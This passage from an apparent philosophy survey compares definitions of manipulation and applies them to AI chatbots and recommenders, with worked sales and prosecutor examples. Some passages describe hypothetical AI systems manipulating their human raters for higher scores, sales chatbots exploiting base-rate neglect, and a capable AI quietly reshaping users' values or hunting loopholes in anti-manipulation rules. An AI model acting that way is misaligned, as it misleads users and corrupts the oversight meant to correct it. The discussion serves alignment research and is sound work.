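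Sunstein takes the moral argument seriously but doesn't rely on it alone. He thinks that, in terms of welfare, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb. It generally works well because people usually know their own interests, but it fails when the manipulator is well informed and means well, as might be true of someone who tricks a desperate smoker into quitting. In a later reply to critics, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, he leaves open whether dignity is part of welfare or a separate value, but insists that nobody can understand what is wrong with manipulation without considering dignity.

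The appeal to autonomy is more open to objection. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulator does not take away his target's choice and usually depends on her making one. She adds that autonomous people would not rationally reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, written partly against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, similarly argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so whether a technology reduces autonomy has to be tested empirically. One reply is that a customer with a false belief about the risk is less able to achieve the goals she has chosen, which is surely a loss of autonomy of some kind. That seems correct, but it makes the wrong depend on her false belief. The argument from respect is needed to show that the seller also wrongs a customer whose belief is true.

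### Definitions for AI systems and in European law

AI researchers have mostly borrowed from several philosophical accounts at once. Bypassing is only one of the routes to manipulation in *Alignment of Language Agents*, where Kenton and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed a definition with these parts:

1. The human registers something from the AI system.
2. The human responds in a way that benefits the system.
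3. The response has at least one of three causes: the system bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human adopted a faulty mental state, or the human was under pressure because the system would impose a cost for refusing.

"Benefit" here means that the human's response scores well on the objective the system was trained on, which developers can often check because they know the objective. This separates manipulation that training rewards from a one-off error. A chatbot rewarded for sales satisfies the clause if it frightens a customer into buying, but not if it garbles a sentence and frightens her into leaving. Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried that a system might manipulate the people who rate its answers into rating them higher, since training would then reinforce the manipulation. They suggested that someone outside the conversation could do the rating.

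Besides leaving out intent, Kenton and colleagues' definition does not require harm to the human, so it covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and even a joke that works by briefly planting a false belief. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about every such case. The definition is reasonable for a monitoring system whose alerts a person will review, but it would be a bad rule for what a chatbot may say, because it would forbid most detective stories, which also mislead readers for a time.

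*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by Google DeepMind researchers and co-authors, defines manipulation more narrowly. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the "cognitive autonomy, quality, and/or integrity" of her decision-making. The last condition excludes harmless uses of heuristics. Because the definition includes "reinforce", a chatbot can manipulate a user who was already inclined to do what it encourages. The Bayesian definition misses this case, because she would have acted the same way without the message.

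The definition applies to outputs that are *likely* to have these effects, which suggests that a tester could examine the text alone. Klenk doubts that this would work. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder, and the words alone don't show which. A tester would probably need the rest of the conversation and some idea of why the system produced the sentence. The paper's own example of a fitness coach is also hard to classify. The coach cites scientifically proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about his body, so the same conversation contains both rational persuasion and manipulation.

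European legislators drew on similar ideas. A 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach* quotes, would have banned systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. Three further conditions had to hold:

- The technique's aim or effect was to distort someone's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
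- It led her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The subliminal techniques in this draft literally bypass reason, and impairing someone's ability to decide subverts it. The harm condition does not come from this view of manipulation. A system that used subliminal images to stop people smoking would treat them exactly as the moral argument forbids, yet it would probably fall outside the ban. So would a system that sold a customer an overpriced warranty, if an average loss of 18 does not count as significant. The clause also doesn't define "manipulative", so it leaves the philosophical dispute to whoever has to apply it. The draft shows how lawmakers approached manipulation, but it is not a guide to the current wording, because they passed the final Act in 2024.

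Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up through long conversations, as when a chatbot deepens a user's low mood over weeks or months with remarks that each seem trivial. Krook also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not stop them from becoming attached to it, and cites evidence that such labels can increase their trust. This matters for the hidden-influence view, on which disclosure is the natural remedy, because a lonely user may know she is talking to an AI and still do as it suggests.

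### Manipulating people with good reasons

Gorin argues that every reading of the dominant view leaves out some manipulation. He first shows that the definition based on a person's own ends is too narrow. In his counterexample, Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James does not lie, exploit a bias or hurry him, and Jacques acts consistently with his own beliefs and values.

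A defender could say that reason has the wider purpose of guiding people towards what they really have reason to do. On this view, James subverts Jacques's reason because he exploits Jacques's mistaken belief that a godless life is not worth living. This is close to Mills's own account, on which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But her remark about causal levers undermines it, because someone who cares only about what works will give good reasons whenever they work best.

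Gorin offers two such cases. In the first, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. In the second, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about global warming, but most voters oppose her policy on it. She adopts the popular position on every other issue, argues for those positions persuasively, wins, and starts working to cut emissions. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the correct ones, so people who vote for her because of her platform have good reasons to do so and act on those reasons.

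Both cases depend on the reader's intuition that they involve manipulation. Green's is the stronger case because her plan succeeds, whereas one could say that the man with the lie prepared to manipulate you but never did. Gorin answers that if you found the man's journal a year later, you would reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. You would also feel justifiably betrayed, which Sunstein treats as a mark of manipulation, even though the advice fully engaged your capacity for reflection.

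Some versions of the hidden-influence view can account for both examples. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, and Gregory Whitfield that a manipulator uses methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Green and the man with the lie both hide their intentions. This concealment can be connected to reason, because people tend to scrutinise an influence less when they don't know its purpose. A voter who had known about Green's priorities would have asked about emissions. But on this view the fault lies in what the speaker conceals, and the arguments themselves may be flawless. The Bayesian definition has the same difficulty, since Green's voters could update perfectly on everything they know.

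In reply, Renzo drops the claim that manipulation bypasses reason. He thinks manipulators turn people's reason against them, interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. Someone can fail to respond to their reasons by doing the wrong thing, or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. This account covers the frightened citizens and the patient who refuses treatment. It is harder to see how it covers Green's voters, who by stipulation do the right thing for the right reasons.

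Accounts of this kind also have to specify which reasons they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the candidates, and says that the approach is hard to evaluate until this is specified. At least for beliefs, Bayes' rule specifies the relevant reasons as the listener's prior and her evidence.

### Charm, testimony and mental shortcuts

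Klenk makes a different objection, that the bypassing view is both too narrow and too wide. It is too narrow because charm and peer pressure do not seem to bypass anyone's reason. A customer may see that the seller is being charming and still buy because refusing would feel rude. Defining manipulation as hidden influence does not solve this, because house buyers often know why the estate agent has filled the kitchen with the smell of fresh cookies, and people who struggle to cancel a subscription know that the company has made it tiresome on purpose. Klenk also objects to requiring secrecy on moral grounds. If an influence stops being manipulation once it is exposed, victims become responsible for spotting it, when regulators should be dealing with the perpetrators.

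The view is too broad because people constantly rely on influences that skip conscious reasoning. They generally accept what a credible source tells them at face value. They also use the recognition heuristic, favouring an option because they have heard of it, which is rational when recognition correlates with what they are looking for. Telling someone the time gets her to believe something without deliberating, and it would be absurd to call that manipulation.

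In his objection, Klenk takes bypassing reason to mean bypassing conscious deliberation, which he considers the common understanding. A defender can reject that reading, because the customer who trusts a good mechanic is responding to a reason, his reliability, even if she never thinks about it. On this broader reading, an influence bypasses reason only if it would move her whether or not there was a reason to be moved.

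The defender then needs a way to tell reliable shortcuts from unreliable ones, and Bayes' rule provides one. Suppose a mechanic predicts failure for 99% of the machines that will fail and for 1% of those that will not. If he says that the customer's machine will fail, the 10% prior rises to about 92%, and she loses little by believing him. If he is right only 80% of the time in each group, his prediction is no stronger evidence than a rattle, and the risk is about 31%. A customer who takes his word will then buy a warranty she should decline. She trusts him in the same way in both cases, and only the probabilities distinguish them. The defender can therefore answer the objection that the bypassing view is too broad, but does so by borrowing a standard from the rival Bayesian definition.

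Peer pressure has no equally good answer. Whitfield says that a manipulator needs only to be able to deny his intentions plausibly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a teenager who nags for a new phone is hiding nothing and could not plausibly deny anything. Kenton and colleagues add a separate clause for pressure to their definition. Klenk objects that a definition with several alternatives takes on the faults of each, and that it makes the instruction "do not manipulate" uninformative, because a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against pressure. He prefers a single criterion based on the influencer's aim.

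A less demanding response is to stop expecting one definition to cover every case. Sunstein conceded in 2015 that his account might miss attempts to change judgments that are properly automatic, such as an attraction to certain foods. In his recent book, *Manipulation*, he doubts that any single definition will cover all manipulation, and he offers two. Counterexamples are much less damaging to a definition that isn't meant to be complete, but such a definition is of little use to a developer who wants to prove that a system never manipulates.

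### Two sales

The two definitions differ most clearly when a bad influence leads to a correct belief, or the reverse. The customer in the earlier example, whose machine rattles and leaks, should put the risk at 64%, but she under-reacts, puts it at 30% and is about to leave without the warranty. A screen by the till then flashes a picture of a flooded kitchen, too quickly for her to notice. Suppose, unrealistically, that such pictures work, so her estimate jumps to 64% and she buys the warranty.

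Her Bayesian counterpart is also at 64% and also buys, so the outcome test finds no manipulation. By the measure of degree, the picture even helped her, since it removed an error of 34 points. On the bypassing view, this is a very clear case of manipulation, because the picture gave her no reason to change her mind and she had no chance to consider it.

A Bayesian can fairly object that a real shop would flash the picture at everyone, including customers whose machines are in good condition, and that a tester who varied the facts would notice. But a kindly shopkeeper might press the button only when a customer has underestimated a serious risk. Like the doctor who picks the tests that will get a reluctant patient into necessary surgery, he never leads anyone to a worse belief. He is still a manipulator only on the bypassing view, and it is hard to believe that view is simply mistaken, because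 the customer might be glad of the warranty and still be angry when she learned about the screen.

Now suppose her machine only rattles. The seller tells her that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled, and he sincerely thinks this means hers has an 80% chance of failing. He explains his commission, works through the sums with her on paper, answers all her questions and urges her to sleep on it. She comes back the next morning, still believing the 80% figure, and buys. Her Bayesian counterpart, at 31%, would not have bought. Her belief is 49 points too high, and the seller's influence counts as manipulation under the outcome test.

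Most people who hold the bypassing view would disagree. The seller hid nothing and did almost everything he could to get her to reflect. He didn't exploit her mistake, because he was making it too. Ordinary usage supports them, since we don't say that two people who get the same sum wrong have manipulated each other.

That verdict rests on the requirement that manipulation be intentional, which is difficult to apply to an AI system. Without that requirement, the seller's explanation counts as subversion on Gorin's function-based reading, because it stopped the customer's reason from serving her ends. A developer who has to judge a chatbot that gives this explanation to a million people might well prefer that reading, and would then reach the same verdict as the Bayesian. The developer and the Bayesian would still disagree about the kindly shopkeeper, who changes his customer's mind in a way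 that she had no opportunity to examine. Under the Bayesian definition, she has no ground for complaint as long as he is right about the machine.

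## Accounts based on trickery, the speaker's aims or later endorsement

The kindly shopkeeper and the seller who gets his sums wrong both want the customer to believe something true. Another seller might want her to believe something he thinks is false. Some philosophers define manipulation by what the speaker is trying to do, so they need neither Bayes' rule nor the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Others ask only whether the listener would accept the result if she knew more and had time to think. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any definition of manipulation can restrain a very capable AI system.

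### Planting a fault

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, defines manipulation as an attempt to get someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an irrational desire or an excessive emotion. Manipulators usually hope that the fault will make the person act as they want. This is close to Mills's view that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones, because someone who acts on a false belief or an exaggerated fear is acting on a bad reason.

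Noggle observes that accounts of this kind typically use the manipulator's own opinion to decide what counts as a fault. Suppose a seller believes that rattles and leaks mean nothing, but tells a customer that they are serious warnings because he wants to sell her a warranty. He is wrong about the signs, and her risk really is 64%. On these accounts he is still manipulating her, because he tried to give her a belief he thought was false, even though she ends up with the right belief and makes the right purchase. The seller who shares his customer's mistake about the rattle is not manipulating her. Both verdicts match the way people blame each other, but the Bayesian outcome test gives the opposite verdict in each case.

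The speaker's standard is harder to apply when there is no single speaker. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and they may disagree about whether its reasons are good. Chatbots are harder still because, as Klenk notes, most people think AI systems lack intentions. Klenk calls this view of manipulation the trickery account. One can still ask whether the company meant to trick anyone. But suppose a company trains a chatbot on sales figures, and the chatbot picks up the "8 in 10" sentence because customers buy after reading it. If nobody at the company notices, nobody has tried to plant a fault. Klenk thinks unintended manipulation may turn out to be a much greater threat than deliberate manipulation with AI.

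The Bayesian definition differs from Noggle's account in three ways. It counts the effect of an influence whether or not anyone intended it, covers only faults in how the listener forms beliefs, and identifies those faults by Bayes' rule instead of the speaker's opinion. The selection test, however, reintroduces the speaker's purpose. These changes let the definition cover the sales chatbot, but they also exclude a liar whose good reputation would convince the Bayesian counterpart too, while Noggle's account still counts him as manipulative.

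The Bayesian definition also has trouble with guilt. Suppose a man wants his wife to cancel a weekend with friends. He sighs that he will manage somehow, though he thinks she has every right to go. She sees what he is doing and believes nothing false, but she feels guilty and stays at home. As with the customer frightened by flooded kitchens, the measure of degree shows no error in her beliefs, and the outcome test gives no firm answer. Noggle's account clearly counts this as manipulation, because the husband tries to make her feel guilt that he knows she doesn't deserve.

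Noggle doubts that a single account can cover everything people call manipulation. He borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. He tricks the police into thinking he is a danger to himself, but he gets his way with the admitting officer by leaving no workable alternative. Noggle compares the first tactic to a trick and the second to a trap, and suggests they may be quite different things. The Bayesian definition does not cover traps either, since a perfectly rational admitting officer would also have admitted Smith.

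The political theorist Keith Dowding, whose work Noggle reviews, instead sets conditions under which persuasion is certainly not manipulative. The speaker must offer the reasons that convinced him, and must want both parties to reach the truth or a genuine agreement. If he appeals to an emotion, he must feel it himself and for the same cause. A politician who fears immigrants because they may vote for his opponents breaks this last condition if he encourages voters to fear them as criminals. A doctor who trusts a vaccine because of the trial data also fails to meet Dowding's conditions if he reassures a nervous patient by mentioning that his own children have had it. But persuasion can fail these conditions without being manipulative, so they do not prove that the doctor is a manipulator.

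### Indifference to the listener's reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal, using a method that was not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. The manipulator uses whatever works. Klenk used to call this "carelessness", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan very carefully.

Klenk's view deals well with Gorin's example of Green, a presidential candidate, which is a problem for both the Bayesian definition and the bypassing view. On Klenk's view, Green manipulates her voters because she chose her sound arguments only for their effect. She would have used bad arguments if they had won more votes.

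For Klenk, the influence must have a function, but nobody has to intend it. A tedious cancellation page has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers had in mind. His main example is YouTube's "watch next" feature, which has the function of keeping people watching. If it offers someone an extremist video, the explanation has nothing to do with whether he has a reason to watch it. This view therefore covers the sales chatbot, which the trickery account misses.

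This view may cover far too much. A host who dims the lights to relax his guests isn't trying to reveal reasons. If a company trains a chatbot to give whatever answers users rate highly, the ratings explain its choice of words, even when it gives someone the correct time of a train. Klenk acknowledges that the view may class too many generative AI systems as manipulative, and says it still needs a fuller account of what revealing reasons involves. He suggests comparing the method the speaker used with the one the speaker would have chosen to reveal reasons.

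A tester could apply this comparison to the rattle. If the seller wanted to help the customer see her reasons, he would tell her that 8 of every 26 machines that rattle fail, but to make a sale, he tells her that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled. Both statements are true, but only the first gives her what she needs, the 31% chance that a rattling machine will fail. In the train time case, the two aims would probably produce the same answer, so the comparison would clear the chatbot. This looks like the most promising way to keep the view from condemning everything, although it works less well when people disagree about which reasons are relevant.

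### Four dimensions

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) instead of settling on one essential feature, and different definitions weight the axes differently. An AI system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has *intent* if it acts on the incentive through something like planning. *Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.

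To find incentives, Carroll and colleagues recommend a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to change a person if a path runs from one of its decisions, through her state of mind, to its reward. For example, a recommender chooses posts and earns a reward for each click. Today's posts affect the user's tastes, which affect tomorrow's clicks. If the company trains the system on total clicks over time, there is a path through her tastes, but if it trains only on the next click, that path disappears.

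This helps with cases that build up slowly. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that draws a user into a long video series, which he keeps watching because he has already spent so many hours on it. Applying the Bayesian definition to this case requires measuring how users respond. The diagram shows the incentive before the system has any users, so designers can change the reward or limit what the system can affect.

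But a system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues also note that an untrained system with random settings could, with a tiny probability, behave as manipulatively as any other. They still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

An action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, so judging harm requires a baseline. The person's starting state is a poor one, because people change anyway, and a news service that updates someone's beliefs has changed her for the better. Carroll and colleagues therefore discuss estimating how her preferences would have developed without the system. They also mention the rule that makes people organ donors unless they opt out, which greatly increases registrations by relying on inertia. It is not clear that this rule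 harms anyone, though one could argue that it overrides people's autonomy.

A profile along four axes helps an engineer look for the source of a problem, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, because someone still has to decide how much of each property makes an influence manipulative.

### Acceptance under better conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, ignores the speaker's aims. A statement is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to do the same to her beliefs. Conditions are semi-ideal when two things are true:

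1. She has seen all the relevant information that is available to humanity, for example on the public internet.
2. She has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

The political theorist James Fishkin had already proposed that a message manipulates someone if it changes her views in a way she would not accept after thinking under good conditions. Tarsney's main addition is to specify those conditions.

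Under the two definitions, a statement can manipulate someone without deceiving them. Suppose a customer who doesn't know what a rattle means puts the risk at 10%, but would put it at 31% under semi-ideal conditions. The seller tells her that a rattle is a strong warning, and her estimate rises to 47%. It was 21 points too low and is now 16 points too high, so the statement has brought her closer to 31% and has not deceived her. But she now buys the warranty, which she would regard as a mistake if she had the information and the time, so the statement has manipulated her.

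Tarsney's listener, under semi-ideal conditions, knows much more than the real customer but may reason just as badly, while the Bayesian counterpart reasons perfectly but knows only what the customer knows. If the seller invents a repair record and the true one is public, the listener will find out, whereas a counterpart who trusts the seller may not. But if the listener would still ignore the base rate after a week with all the data, and so still put the risk at 80%, then on Tarsney's account the "8 in 10" sentence neither deceives nor manipulates the customer. This is a serious gap, because a system trained on sales would learn to use mistakes like base-rate neglect.

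Tarsney deliberately does not assume good reasoning. He thinks that if developers decide which beliefs are rational, they will be tempted to build paternalistic systems. A system designed to make people believe what the evidence supports might hide the side effects of vaccines so that people keep their well-founded belief that vaccines are generally safe. But his own definition doesn't fully exclude this. If someone who had read everything would agree that vaccines are generally safe, hiding the side effects may move her towards the belief she would endorse, and then it is not deceptive about that question. Tarsney accepts that his definition judges an influence by its outcome rather than its process. Like Klenk, he rejects covertness as a condition.

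The word "endorse" in Tarsney's account avoids one problem with the Bayesian counterpart. Suppose the seller advises the customer to have a friend check her arithmetic, and she does. Her Bayesian counterpart never makes mistakes in arithmetic and would not have bothered, so the Bayesian outcome test classes this good advice as manipulation. Tarsney asks what the better-informed customer would want her actual self to do, given her actual limitations, and she would surely want her to get the sum checked. He abandoned an earlier version of his account, which asked what the idealised person would do in the real person's place, because of a similar problem: someone who already has all the information has no reason to look for more, even when the real person should.

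Tarsney's conditions also have the practical advantage that researchers can approximate them. They could record people's beliefs at the start, after talking to a chatbot, and after a long period of study, and see whether the chatbot had moved people away from their considered views. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can easily produce many variants of each model. He therefore proposes training separate AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context. A Bayesian calculation takes much less work for a question about washing machines, but for most political questions nobody can supply likelihoods that both sides would accept.

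The accounts disagree about the sales considered so far:

| Sale | Bayesian outcome test | Noggle | Klenk | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller honestly miscalculates and shows his working | Manipulation | No | No | Manipulation, if study would reveal the error |
| Shopkeeper flashes a picture that corrects her estimate | No | Probably not | Manipulation | No |
| Seller cites signs he thinks are meaningless, but they are real | No | Manipulation | Manipulation | No |

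A company that wants to know whether its chatbot leaves people worse informed should prefer the Bayesian test or Tarsney's. Only Klenk's account counts the shopkeeper's picture as manipulation.

Tarsney's standard also depends on the listener staying much the same person. A chatbot that talks with her for years may change what she would endorse after reflection, and then her considered judgment is partly the chatbot's doing. Byrnes worries about this kind of influence in particular.

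### Whether the distinction makes sense

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes looks for a "True Name" for manipulation, meaning a definition robust enough to build into the motives of a very capable AI. He suspects that there isn't one. He thinks people consider a person manipulated when they trace his action back to someone else's free will instead of his own. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people feel that the press was really Bob's doing. According to Byrnes, this intuition treats free choices as having no earlier causes. But biology and circumstances cause everyone's desires, and the better an observer can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice was truly his. This matters for a very capable AI because it could predict people very well.

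Byrnes adds that the labels partly express approval or disapproval, since people call influence they like "counsel" and influence they dislike "manipulation". People who become good at influencing others usually think of themselves as counsellors. He fears that an AI with a goal of its own and a rule against manipulation would gradually change people's norms to suit the goal, and regard each step as helpful advice.

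The Bayesian definition does not mention free will, so this argument doesn't refute it directly. The definition compares how two listeners respond to a message, and both responses can have causes. But it takes the listener's wants as given, and Byrnes is mainly worried about influence on wants. Max Harms, another writer on AI alignment, has proposed a stopgap. His AI would compare a person's values with what they would have been if it had done nothing, and would penalize any difference. The penalty applies to good advice and bad manipulation alike, because Harms does not know how to distinguish them formally. He admits that it would discourage the AI from discussing the history of philosophy.

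Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied in the comments on the essay that he meant only a person's basic values, not their plans. The AI is allowed to tell Harms that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It should not tell him harrowing stories about the suffering of pigs that change how much he cares about pigs, unless it needs to counteract some other pressure on his values. Byrnes conceded that he may have overstated his criticism, but he has no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

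Other readers questioned the link to free will. One described manipulation without mentioning free will, as an AI telling someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give him incorrect beliefs, which he then acts on in a way that serves the AI's preferences. Byrnes answered that he had only wanted to leave open the possibility that no good definition exists. The reader's description seems coherent, but it covers deception and not the harder case of changed desires.

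Another commenter proposed a test that also applies to desires. It adapts the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, under which a person should trust her own future opinions. Some changes of mind fail the test, such as those caused by drink or by someone who makes her doubt her memory. Many people avoid heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not accept that route to wanting it. Similarly, a shopper should start worrying today if she learns that a good mechanic will convince her tomorrow that the machine is failing, but not if she learns that a salesman with a flashing screen will do so. The commenter calls the acceptable routes "legitimate" and admits that what makes them so is still an open question.

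A third reply was to leave the decision to people. The user tells the AI not to do anything she would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. A critic answered that an AI with its own goal would look for methods she would not recognise as manipulation at the time, but would have objected to if she had seen the plan in advance. The defender thought an AI that truly wanted to follow instructions would not search for such loopholes. If so, the proposal is safe only for an AI whose motives are already good.

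A commenter also summarised, with low confidence, an idea from the Alignment Research Center. The AI would act only if the person's possible future selves approved on the whole, counting the selves that would result from each action it could take. Before showing her an extremely persuasive advertisement for paperclips, it would consult the selves who never saw it. They could ask an honest AI what the world would be like if she had seen the advertisement, learn that it would be full of paperclips, and object. This prevents the advertisement from creating its own approval. But someone must choose how to weigh the different selves, and the commenter recalled that at least one researcher later came to think the idea was not enough.

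The simplest proposal is that an AI should not optimise for what people end up wanting. It could give them information that changes their minds, but it would not choose the information for that effect. In the essay, Byrnes says this idea has a lot going for it, but he rejects it because he wants advanced AI to explain new and difficult ideas, including how to make AI safe, and he thinks an AI cannot do this well unless it cares whether people understand. One reader suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but doesn't try to change their conclusion if they understand and still disagree. Another would allow it to influence beliefs only in limited ways that suit the situation, for example by leaving an open note about its concerns instead of framing a discussion to get the result it prefers.

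The compromise is attractive because developers could apply it in training, by rewarding a chatbot for what its users understand and never for what they decide. It would not stop a chatbot that is sincerely wrong, and one commenter compared Byrnes's ideal explainer to a conspiracy theorist who earnestly wants everyone to understand his theory. It would also let the chatbot choose which arguments to explain, so a user could understand all of those it chose and still have heard only one side.

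## Can a perfect Bayesian be manipulated?

The Bayesian definition counts an influence as manipulation only if it needs the listener to depart from Bayes' rule, so by definition nobody can manipulate a perfect Bayesian. But a speaker can still steer such a listener by choosing what evidence she sees, relying on something false that she already believes, or changing what she wants or remembers. For example, a user who has heard only one side may still reason faultlessly about what she heard. If any of these methods is manipulation, the definition is too narrow.

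### An investigation designed to convict

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show that a speaker can gain from influencing a listener who updates perfectly, even when she knows that he chose her evidence "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit".

The judge and the prosecutor both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law makes him report the full result. The judge knows which investigation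 he chose.

With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a flawed one. Suppose it incriminates every guilty defendant and also a share *x* of the innocent ones. When the result is incriminating, the judge's posterior is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x}$$

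This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*x* is no more than 0.3, so *x* can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor chooses that value, and the results for 1,000 defendants are:

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convicted | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 300 | 300 | 600 | 70% |

No other investigation would get him more convictions. The judge's belief has to average 30% over all the results she might see, and she convicts only when it is at least 50%. If she convicts in a share *c* of cases, those cases contribute at least 0.5*c* to the average of 0.3, so *c* cannot exceed 0.6.

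The judge's 50% threshold makes this possible. The prosecutor loses nothing when a result clears a defendant, because the judge would have acquitted that defendant anyway. He can therefore let the investigation clear some defendants, which makes its other results convincing enough for her to convict. A washing machine seller could use the same method. Suppose 10% of machines will fail, a repair costs 200 and a warranty costs 80, so a customer buys the warranty if the risk of failure is at least 40%. If the seller's inspection flags every machine that will fail and one in six of the others, a flagged machine has exactly a 40% chance of failing. He sells the warranty to 25% of customers, compared with 10% under an accurate inspection. Customers pay 20 on average, the same as with no inspection, but an accurate inspection would have cut this to 8.

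The example requires the prosecutor to commit to disclosing even the results he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and that researchers have to register drug trials in advance. They also show that the outcome would be the same if the prosecutor could withhold results, provided that whatever he disclosed was verifiable and the judge knew which investigation he ran, because his silence would make her suspicious.

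Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, a survey of such models, starts from the problem that a rational listener ignores a speaker who would say the same thing whatever the facts were. Little lists five ways round this:

- Some messages cost less to send if the news is good.
- The speaker and listener share some interests.
- The listener can verify the facts.
- The speaker cares about his reputation.
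- The speaker commits himself in advance to a policy on what to reveal.

Little thinks that commitment rarely explains ordinary conversation and better fits lasting institutions, such as a news outlet with an editorial line. A chatbot is probably like the news outlet, because its developer trains it once and it then brings the same habits to millions of conversations. But unlike the judge, who knows the prosecutor's policy, hardly any users know what their chatbot tends to leave out.

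### Did the prosecutor manipulate the judge?

The judge in this example follows Bayes' rule, so after either result she holds the same belief and makes the same decision as her Bayesian counterpart. The outcome test therefore detects no manipulation, and the measure of degree is zero. The prosecutor also passes the selection test, because his plan does not rely on her making a mistake.

One could still argue that the prosecutor manipulated her. He could have found out the truth but deliberately chose an investigation that obscured it. The investigation gains him 600 convictions. She gains nothing, because it replaces 300 wrongful acquittals with 300 wrongful convictions. Klenk's account would clearly count this as manipulation, because he did not choose his method to reveal reasons to her.

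On the other side, the judge doesn't believe anything false. She knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, and by her own standards convicting them is no worse than acquitting them. The innocent defendants have a serious complaint, but it is against a system that lets one side decide what evidence will exist. The judge is more like the admitting officer in Rudinow's example, whom Smith left with no workable alternative, than like someone who falls for a trick.

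It matters that the judge knows the prosecutor's method. Suppose she wrongly believed that the investigation never incriminates innocent people. The prosecutor could then use an investigation that incriminates everybody. She would convict all 1,000 defendants and be right only 30% of the time, whereas a judge who knew the method would acquit them all. A Bayesian who knows how the evidence was produced can always act as if she had not seen it, so she never expects to do worse with it than without it. This guarantee is the best reason to say that the prosecutor did not manipulate the judge, and it no longer holds if he conceals his method.

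### True but partial information

Franke and van Rooij describe a decision in which true information can harm someone who updates correctly. A listener chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble whose payoff depends on which of six equally likely states is actual. The gamble pays −1, 1, 3, 7, −1 and 1 in states 1 to 6, an average of 5/3, so without further information she takes the sure 2.

Now someone truthfully tells her that the state is neither 5 nor 6. The four remaining payoffs average 5/2, so she switches to the gamble. If the state is actually 1, she loses 1 when she could have had 2. But always being told whether the state was among the first four would raise her average payoff from 2 to 7/3, so the information is not bad in itself.

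The danger comes from a speaker who wants her to gamble in every state and chooses what to tell her accordingly. He never has to lie, because whatever the state is, he can truthfully say it is either that state or state 4, where the gamble pays 7.

| Actual state | Gamble pays | He says | Literal listener expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | "1 or 4" | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | "2 or 4" | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | "3 or 4" | 5 |
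| 4 | 7 | "4" | 7 |
| 5 | −1 | "4 or 5" | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | "4 or 6" | 4 |

A literal Bayesian takes the gamble every time and averages 5/3, which is less than she would get by not listening. If she is the standard of comparison, the speaker has not manipulated anyone.

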